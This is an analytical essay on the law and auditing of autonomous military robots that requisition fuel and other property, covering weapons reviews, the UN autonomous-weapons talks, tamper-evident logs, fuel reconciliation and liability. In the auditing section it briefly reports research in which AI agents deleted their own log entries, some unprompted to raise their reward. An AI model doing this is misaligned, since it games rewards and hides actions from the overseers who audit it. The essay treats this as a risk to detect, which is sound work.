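The United States has one of the most detailed published review systems. US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Department of Defense Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Reviewers ask three main questions, none of which concerns property: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They also consider any restrictions on the weapon's use.

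Directive 3000.09 is the American policy on autonomy in weapons. According to McKee and Colclough, it requires reviews when the military intends to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon, but leaves the procedure to the general rules. The version issued in January 2023 deals with weapons that can select and engage targets, and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an unarmed robot that gathers fuel. It would cover an armed robot that does the same job, but only because of the robot's weapon.

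Directive 5000.01, on buying equipment, may be more useful because it covers information systems as well as weapons. It requires both to comply with treaties, custom and the law of war. A software agent that finds and orders supplies is an information system, so American lawyers could use the directive to check the agent against the rules on property.

Other states' published positions also concentrate on weapons, but some leave more room for supply functions:

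| State | Published position | Possible effect on a supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Reviews weapons, means and methods; its 2024 guide added a functional step | Could add property rules to the functional step |
| Denmark | Reviews weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems | An unarmed robot probably falls outside |
| Germany | Reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of operations | Could check an agent against the rules for a particular place |
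| Netherlands and Switzerland | Review weapon systems; in 2017 they called the scope of "means" open to debate | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Conducts a further review after any change in a system's use or capability | Would probably review an armed robot that gained a fuel pump |

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, describes the German practice and presents it as a useful model for AI. The practice fits the taking of property well, because the lawfulness of using a company's server depends on where the server is and who owns it. Its weakness is that lawyers helping to plan an operation may feel pressure to approve the tools it needs.

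Australia planned to test its functional step for 12 to 24 months from March 2024. The trial concerned targeting, but a state that already examines software function by function would only need to add rules to cover takings.

### Systems modified at the front

Soldiers often modify equipment faster than lawyers can review it. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers might need to update the software within hours. Under US Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid, and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this office a single point of failure that cannot keep up with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine.

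They suggest three reforms. Lawyers in military units could conduct a preliminary review and send it up for final approval. Headquarters could approve a basic system and let regional commands review modifications. Or the central office could set up a faster board, with software to identify the most urgent cases.

Changes to an unarmed supply robot may not require any legal review. Suppose a mechanic fits a pump and hose to a delivery robot that previously carried only its own army's fuel. The robot can now take other people's fuel, which is a substantial change in its use. But the army's rules on modified weapons do not apply, because the robot is not a weapon. To close this gap, a state would have to require a review whenever anyone gives a machine, armed or unarmed, a new way to take property.

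Local lawyers could do much of this work. They are more likely than a central office to know which merchants have fuel to spare and which tank belongs to the clinic. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that, for cyber operations, advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI in the field.

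A sensible division of authority would let local lawyers approve new sources and reduced limits within the original conditions, and leave new kinds of taking to the central office. The army can normally send a tanker while it waits for an answer. If an enemy has painted false markings on fuel tanks, the unit can disable the pump immediately, since nobody needs legal approval to stop taking property.

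### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report containing elements for a possible agreement. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without human intervention. A robot that can only take fuel does not meet this description.

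The description could still cover some supply robots for other reasons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A water carrier would therefore count if it had a gun that could select and engage targets by itself. Sari adds that parts of a network might fall within the description merely because they can help to identify targets, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. A fuel-gathering robot, for example, could need a review if it shared its camera images with a targeting network.

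An earlier draft of the report, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed legal reviews among the measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations, although Article 36 already required most states to conduct them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to remove the reference to additional obligations. By September, the paragraph on reviews used "must". Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the word reflects only each state's existing obligations.

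Under the December 2025 draft, reviewers were to consider whether international law would prohibit the use of a weapon. This wording is broad enough to include pillage, so a review of an armed robot would have to cover its pump for taking fuel. But reviewers were to examine only those modifications that significantly affected the weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. Adding a pump to an armed robot would not change how it selects targets, and "anticipated effects" probably does not include a farmer's loss of diesel.

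The other proposals also focused on force. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. By then, the group's chair had prepared a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems, but deleted it on 3 September because states could not agree on its wording, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

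Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia told a preparatory meeting that it welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to work towards international rules but did not commit to a treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The talks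 will continue until 2028.

The November decision keeps the talks limited to lethal autonomous weapons, so neither it nor the September report sets rules for machines that only take supplies. Negotiators could change this for armed systems by adding one sentence that requires reviews to cover every function that international law regulates. Unarmed supply robots would remain outside the talks, and states would have to cover them in their own review procedures.

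## Recording, auditing and answering for what was taken

An army needs reliable records of what its robots took so that it can pay owners and investigate unlawful takings. Armies could adapt research on audit logs for AI agents, which mostly concerns civilian software, and American rules on small purchases in the field, which are written for human buyers.

### What to record

Suppose a robot requisitions 250 litres of diesel from a private filling station in occupied territory. A full record would have ten fields:

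| Field | Example entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Diesel | Fuel sensor |
| Quantity | 250 litres | Pump meter |
| Place | Filling station, with coordinates | Navigation system |
| Time | 3 June, 14:05 to 14:12 | Clock |
| Presumed owner | The station's registered owner | Business register |
| Legal ground | Requisition | Constraint layer |
| Authority | Order 17, signed by the local commander | Headquarters |
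| Evidence used | Photograph of the sign, register entry, stock figures | Recogniser and local officials |
| Receipt | Number 482, given to the manager | Robot |
| Payment | Due on 10 June, paid on 8 June | Paying office |

The owner is only "presumed" because someone else may later prove ownership. If that happens, the army should add a correction and keep the original entry, so that investigators can see what information the system had at the time. They also need the photograph itself, which may help them tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

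A log can include an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database query but not what the agent asked for or received. Similarly, an entry reading "pump opened, 14:05" could not confirm a farmer's claim for 250 litres because it omits the amount pumped. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found a similar weakness in a draft internet standard, whose minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

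The authority field should include an officer's name as well as an order number. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

The log should also include refused requests. If the constraint layer refused six requests from a robot at a hospital and the hospital's fuel then disappeared, investigators would know to start with that robot.

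The owner's receipt can be shorter than the full record. It should state, in the local language, what the robot took, how much, when, and which office will pay. If the owner is away, the robot could leave the receipt at the property and the army could file a copy with the local council.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single digit in the text produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same hash.

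Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the text of entry number *n*, *hₙ* is its hash and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes entry 17 from 250 litres to 150, its hash changes, which changes the hash of every later entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes.

A person who controls the whole log could get around this by recalculating the hashes from entry 17 onwards. The army therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the unit, who keeps it as a checkpoint. Checkpoints also reveal whether anyone has deleted the most recent entries. They do not protect entries made since the last checkpoint, so if a robot had been out of contact for three days, someone could still rewrite its entries from that period. If the robot printed each entry's hash on the receipt,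 the owners would hold checkpoints too.

The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system made it. If a robot classifies a farmer's truck as an enemy army vehicle, the log will preserve the mistake. The chain also does not reveal a taking that nobody entered, because the next entry links to the previous one as usual. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, expressly excludes completeness from its goals.

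Missing log entries are a realistic problem. Ordinary faults lose records, and agents sometimes delete them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites research in which some agents deleted entries from their own logs on request, and others did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

A counter inside the fuel valve would let auditors compare the number of times the valve opened with the number of log entries. The planning software should not be able to reset it. But the counter would miss any fuel that arrives by another route, such as a jerrycan. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the component that numbered them, and the range estimated from those numbers almost never included the true total.

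### Field ordering officers and pay agents

The US military already has a system for small purchases by dispersed units. A field ordering officer chooses and orders the goods, and a pay agent holds the money and pays the seller. *Separation of Duties*, part of the Army's rules on purchase cards, quotes the Defense Department's general principle that different people should handle contracting, receiving, certifying the voucher and paying. A dishonest buyer then needs someone else's help to pay for goods that never arrived.

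In the Marine Corps, four offices support these purchases: contracting, supply, budgeting and disbursing, according to Good and Stark (2024), in *Evaluation and Application of the Field Ordering Officer and Pay Agent Program*. A machine purchase could keep the same separation:

| Duty | Who or what could perform it |
|---|---|
| Contracting | Software finds a seller and drafts the order; an ordering officer approves it |
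| Receiving | An independent meter measures the delivery |
| Certifying | An official outside the unit compares the order, meter reading and invoice |
| Paying | A separate payment system releases the money after certification |

If one program did all four jobs, a single fault or intruder could invent a delivery and pay for it.

The Air Force's *Field Ordering Officer Appointments* and the Army's *Ordering officer appointments* both require ordering officers to be appointed in writing and bar them from delegating their authority, so an officer could not pass it on to software. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Unit Commander's Guide to Paying Agents Handbook* (2010) likewise limited the role of pay agent to people, who had to attend a class and pass a test.

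The Air Force requires every transaction to be checked within 30 days, while the Army requires purchase records to be examined at least once a year. Both rules require reviewers to look for buyers who split a purchase to stay under a spending limit. A supply robot might split requisitions in the same way. Monthly checks suit machines better than yearly ones because a faulty robot could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in a year.

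Even detailed rules can fail in wartime. *Control of Cash Provided to South-Central Iraq* (2005), an audit by the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction (SIGIR), examined about $119.9 million in cash that pay agents had received for local projects. The agents and the office that supplied them could not properly account for more than $96.6 million in cash and receipts. Some forms were missing, and one agent had submitted duplicate receipts worth $168,592. The region had also paid out more than $18 million before February 2004, although the forms on file at the supplying office showed it had received no cash by then.

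This money was for reconstruction, not military supplies, but fuel is also easy to steal. Slate's *The Fraud of War* (2015) reported that commanders were typically too distracted by the war to check carefully for missing fuel. Officers accounted for about four-fifths of the value of the known fraud by military personnel in Iraq, so audits should cover all ranks.

Good and Stark interviewed eight specialists and found more recent problems. Each purchasing team has a legal spending limit, but its software cannot enforce it. Teams often track purchases in spreadsheets, and ordering officers can click through their minimum training online. The software also needs an internet connection, and few Marines practise with the paper form used without one. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but the missing spending cap is a fault in the software itself.

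The U.S. Army's *New portal streamlines field ordering officer capabilities* describes a web portal that replaces much of the manual work. A purchasing robot would also need to work offline, storing its spending cap on board and uploading its records later.

### Reconciling the fuel

Auditors can check a log against the fuel itself. Suppose a unit of robots starts June with 2,000 litres of diesel, and the army issues it another 10,000. The robots burn 11,400 litres and have 1,900 left at the end of the month.

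*fuel obtained elsewhere = fuel burned + final stock − initial stock − fuel issued*

This gives 11,400 + 1,900 − 2,000 − 10,000 = 1,300 litres. The log shows that the robots bought, captured or requisitioned 1,000 litres, which leaves 300 litres to explain.

The gap does not prove that a robot took 300 litres unlawfully. Diesel expands by roughly 0.08% per degree Celsius, so 10,000 litres issued at 10°C would grow by about 160 litres at 30°C. If the engines' meters read 1% too high, they would overstate the amount burned by about 110 litres. Together, these effects could account for 270 of the 300 litres. Another unit might also have lent some fuel without recording it.

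The auditors should therefore test the meters, correct for temperature and repeat the calculation for each robot and each day. They might find that one robot's log has no entry for 02:10, when the robot was parked beside a farm and its fuel level rose by 240 litres, more than heat and small meter errors would explain.

Zhao's method helps to decide what the auditors can conclude. To make a claim checkable, the army has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In this case, the claim might be that every taking of fuel in June had a legal basis under version 3 of the army's rules. There are three possible verdicts:

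- **Contradicted**, if the records establish even one unlawful taking.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records include every taking and each one was lawful.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases.

Until the 300 litres are explained, the auditors can neither confirm nor reject the claim, even if every logged taking was lawful. If they establish that the robot drained the farmer's tank without authority, that finding contradicts the claim.

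A unit's fuel total can balance even when fuel has been stolen. If an operator secretly sells 500 litres of army diesel and a robot secretly takes 500 litres from a village, the unit ends the month with the expected amount. Auditors would need gauge readings from individual robots, or a complaint from the village, to discover either theft.

The same method works for other resources if someone keeps an independent measurement. Auditors can check logged water use against tank levels, and an agent's logged computing time against the server owner's electricity use and network records.

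### Claims, inspections and satellite images

Owners may know about takings that the army doesn't know about. A claims office should accept claims without receipts, because owners are least likely to get a receipt when the taking is unlawful. Staff can then check whether any robot was nearby at the time. Owners who fear the army should be able to file through a lawyer, the local council or a relief organisation.

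Auditors can also use claims to estimate how many takings are missing from every record. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations from two incomplete samples. Suppose the robots' logs contain 40 takings in a district and owners report 30, of which 24 are also in the logs. The logs therefore contain 80% of the reported takings. If they also contain 80% of all takings, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different takings, so about four are in neither.

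Theodoro tested a more elaborate version on AI agents' actions, shutting down parts of the logging system so that it lost real records. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting them as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without an independent record of the final state of the agents' environment, the range contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

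For fuel, the nearest equivalent to that record is the level in the owners' tanks, which is another reason to accept their evidence.

The method can fail without any sign in its results. In one of Theodoro's simulations, actions that the final state did not show were a fifth more likely to be missing from the other logs, and the range contained the true total only 19% of the time. Similarly, robots may be less likely to log takings from houses whose owners have fled and cannot complain. The estimate would then be too low.

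Inspectors from outside the unit can measure fuel stocks without warning, look for broken valve seals and interview merchants. They can also compare the hash of a robot's software with that of the approved version. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the software since the legal review.

**Satellite images** are most useful for detecting environmental damage. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and each pixel in their sharpest images covers 10 by 10 metres. If a forest contains 250 cubic metres of timber per hectare, clearing enough trees for 100 cubic metres would leave a gap of 0.4 hectares, or 40 pixels. Analysts could probably see that gap in a cloudless image. They might miss the removal of the same amount of timber if robots took single trees from all over the forest.

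These images also cannot show how much water a robot pumped from a village well. Satellites that measure gravity can detect changes in groundwater, but only across very large regions. An image that clearly shows felled trees usually does not show who cut them, and shelling, fire or residents short of firewood may have caused the damage. Investigators have to compare the images with the robots' positions and visit the site. Commercial satellite companies can also delay or withhold images of a war zone.

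### Who may see the logs

A complete log could show an enemy where robots patrol, how far they can travel and when they run short of fuel. It could also endanger merchants who sold to the army willingly, because their own side might treat them as collaborators. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that complete logs of civilian AI agents are also valuable targets for attackers.

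The logs would be far less useful if only the army could see them. A commander could call every embarrassing entry secret, and an owner could not use the records to support a claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that "authorised parties" should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, but does not specify who those parties are. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024), a declaration on military AI that 54 states had endorsed by 2024 says that defence personnel should be able to audit how states develop their systems. The declaration is not binding, and this measure does not mention access for owners or outside investigators.

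Different people need different parts of the log:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Owner | The record of their own property, without the robot's route |
| Claims office | Records for the place and date of a claim |
| Military auditors outside the unit | The full log |
| Judges and parliamentary investigators with clearance | Full records for a case or period |
| Public | Totals for each district, after a delay |

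Giving owners the records of what was taken from them reveals little, since they usually know that the robot came. Sharing records with investigators who want to compare them across a whole district conflicts more with secrecy, because together those records show how the army operates.

Encryption can reduce the conflict. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry by default and lets the operator reveal selected entries. Outsiders don't have to trust the operator to check that nobody has altered the log. But a unit commander who has the only key can still refuse to reveal anything, so the army could also give keys to its auditors and to a court.

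International investigators have less access. Additional Protocol I provides for a fact-finding commission, which may publish its findings only if all parties to the conflict ask it to. The Rome Statute lets states refuse to give the International Criminal Court evidence that would harm their national security. National investigations, such as Uganda's inquiry into its forces' conduct in Congo, are therefore especially important.

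An army should keep the records for decades, because compensation may be decided long after a war. The International Court of Justice did not set the compensation Uganda owed until 2022, almost 20 years after the fighting ended. The American rules on ordering officers require units to keep inspection findings for only three years in the Air Force and one in the Army.

### The state's duty to compensate

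The state is answerable first. Under Article 3 of Hague Convention IV, a warring state that violates the Hague Regulations must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats this rule for violations of the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions.

Payment for a lawful requisition is different from compensation for a violation. An army owes a merchant for 250 litres of fuel that it properly requisitioned, even though nobody did anything wrong. If a robot took the fuel without authority, the state owes compensation, which may also cover losses such as a harvest that spoiled because the farmer could not run a tractor.

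Both articles refer to "persons" in the armed forces. A robot is not a person, but the state is still liable because its armed forces chose and deployed it. West quotes the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who argues that designing, programming, maintaining and activating an autonomous weapon are all attributable to the state that deploys it. In his view, a state that uses systems based on probabilities accepts the risk of errors. The same reasoning applies to a robot that misidentifies the owner of a fuel tank.

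An honest mistake is a weak defence for a government whose army breaches the property rules, since the army's belief that a taking was lawful does not make it so. The army has also had the benefit of the fuel. Under the general rules on state responsibility, a state can plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. Even if that plea succeeds, the state may still have to compensate the owner for material loss.

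An owner with a legal claim may still not be paid. Courts in countries including Germany and Japan have refused to let individuals sue under Article 3, so owners have often depended on their own government to negotiate for them. Neither article applies to civil wars, where owners have to rely mainly on national law. An army that wants owners to be paid should set up a claims procedure before it deploys the robots.

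### Commanders, operators and developers

Commanders are responsible for their own orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty of war crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

West argues that this doctrine works for autonomous weapons. She asks whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a lawful and intended use, and responded properly to malfunctions or misuse. In her view, a commander who fails any of these tests is liable if a war crime results.

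Her argument is less convincing for takings because a robot, unlike a human subordinate, cannot commit a crime. If no person intended to deprive the owner of fuel, there may be no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish. A commander's poor understanding of the robot could still justify dismissal or a charge under military law.

An audit can change a commander's legal position. Suppose a monthly report shows that robots have been draining farmers' tanks without authority, and the commander sends them out again with the same software. Under the Rome Statute, a person who knows that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events can count as intending it, and the report would be strong evidence that the commander knew. Prosecutors would probably charge unlawful seizure of enemy property rather than pillage, because pillage at the International Criminal Court also requires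 private use.

Operators are responsible if they bypass the constraint layer, forge an order or use a robot to steal for themselves. An operator who follows approved procedures and receives a wrong result from the recogniser has usually done nothing criminal. An operator who approves 200 referrals in a night without reading them is harder to judge. That operator may have been negligent, but so may the officers who designed the job.

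Developers are harder to prosecute for war crimes because they often write the software in peacetime, with no knowledge of the conflict in which an army will later use it. These obstacles don't apply to a developer who knowingly adds a way around the constraint layer during a war so that soldiers can loot.

Civil liability is more promising. Blycha and colleagues explain that foreseeability in negligence depends on the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. They argue that deployers should now expect agents to exceed their instructions sometimes, because such incidents are public. A company that sells a fuel-seeking robot would similarly struggle to argue that an unauthorised taking was unforeseeable. The state should compensate the owner first and then recover the money from the company under their contract, so that a farmer, for example, does not have to sue a foreign software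 developer.

### Whether a machine's lack of intent leaves a gap

*Warfare* (2026) summarises the main argument for an accountability gap, which is that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law loses its power to encourage responsible use. It also gives the reply that a person still decided to use the machine. The argument for a gap is strongest when the machine does something that the person could not have predicted.

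West replies that the same gap exists with ordinary weapons, since civilians can die without anyone committing a crime. Following Seixas-Nunes, she distinguishes a malfunction, which is an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an error, which is an unforeseeable software failure. Neither makes anyone criminally liable if no person was at fault.

Four cases show where liability would probably fall if a robot took fuel in occupied territory:

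| What happened | State | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| An operator bypasses the constraint layer to take a farmer's diesel | Liable | Operator can face criminal charges |
| A commander ignores an audit and the unlawful takings continue | Liable | Commander may face criminal charges |
| A well-tested recogniser mistakes a merchant's tank for enemy army property | Liable | Probably nobody |
| A valve jams and the robot pumps 40 litres more than the order allows | Should pay for the extra fuel | Nobody, unless poor maintenance caused the fault |

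The claim of a gap is therefore partly right, because in the third case a merchant has lost fuel unlawfully and no court can convict anyone. The gap is wider for takings than West's discussion of weapons suggests, because the crime of pillage depends heavily on intent. But the state remains liable, and money is a better remedy for the loss of fuel than for a death.

However, compensation deters less than prison does, because taxpayers pay it, often years later, and the officers who chose the software may never notice. Compensation also depends on evidence, so a state that kept no log could escape both kinds of liability in practice.

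States could narrow the gap by making it an offence under military law to deploy a resource-acquiring system without a working log, or to keep using one after an audit has found unlawful takings. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the officer did or neglected to do, and the machine's lack of intent would not matter.
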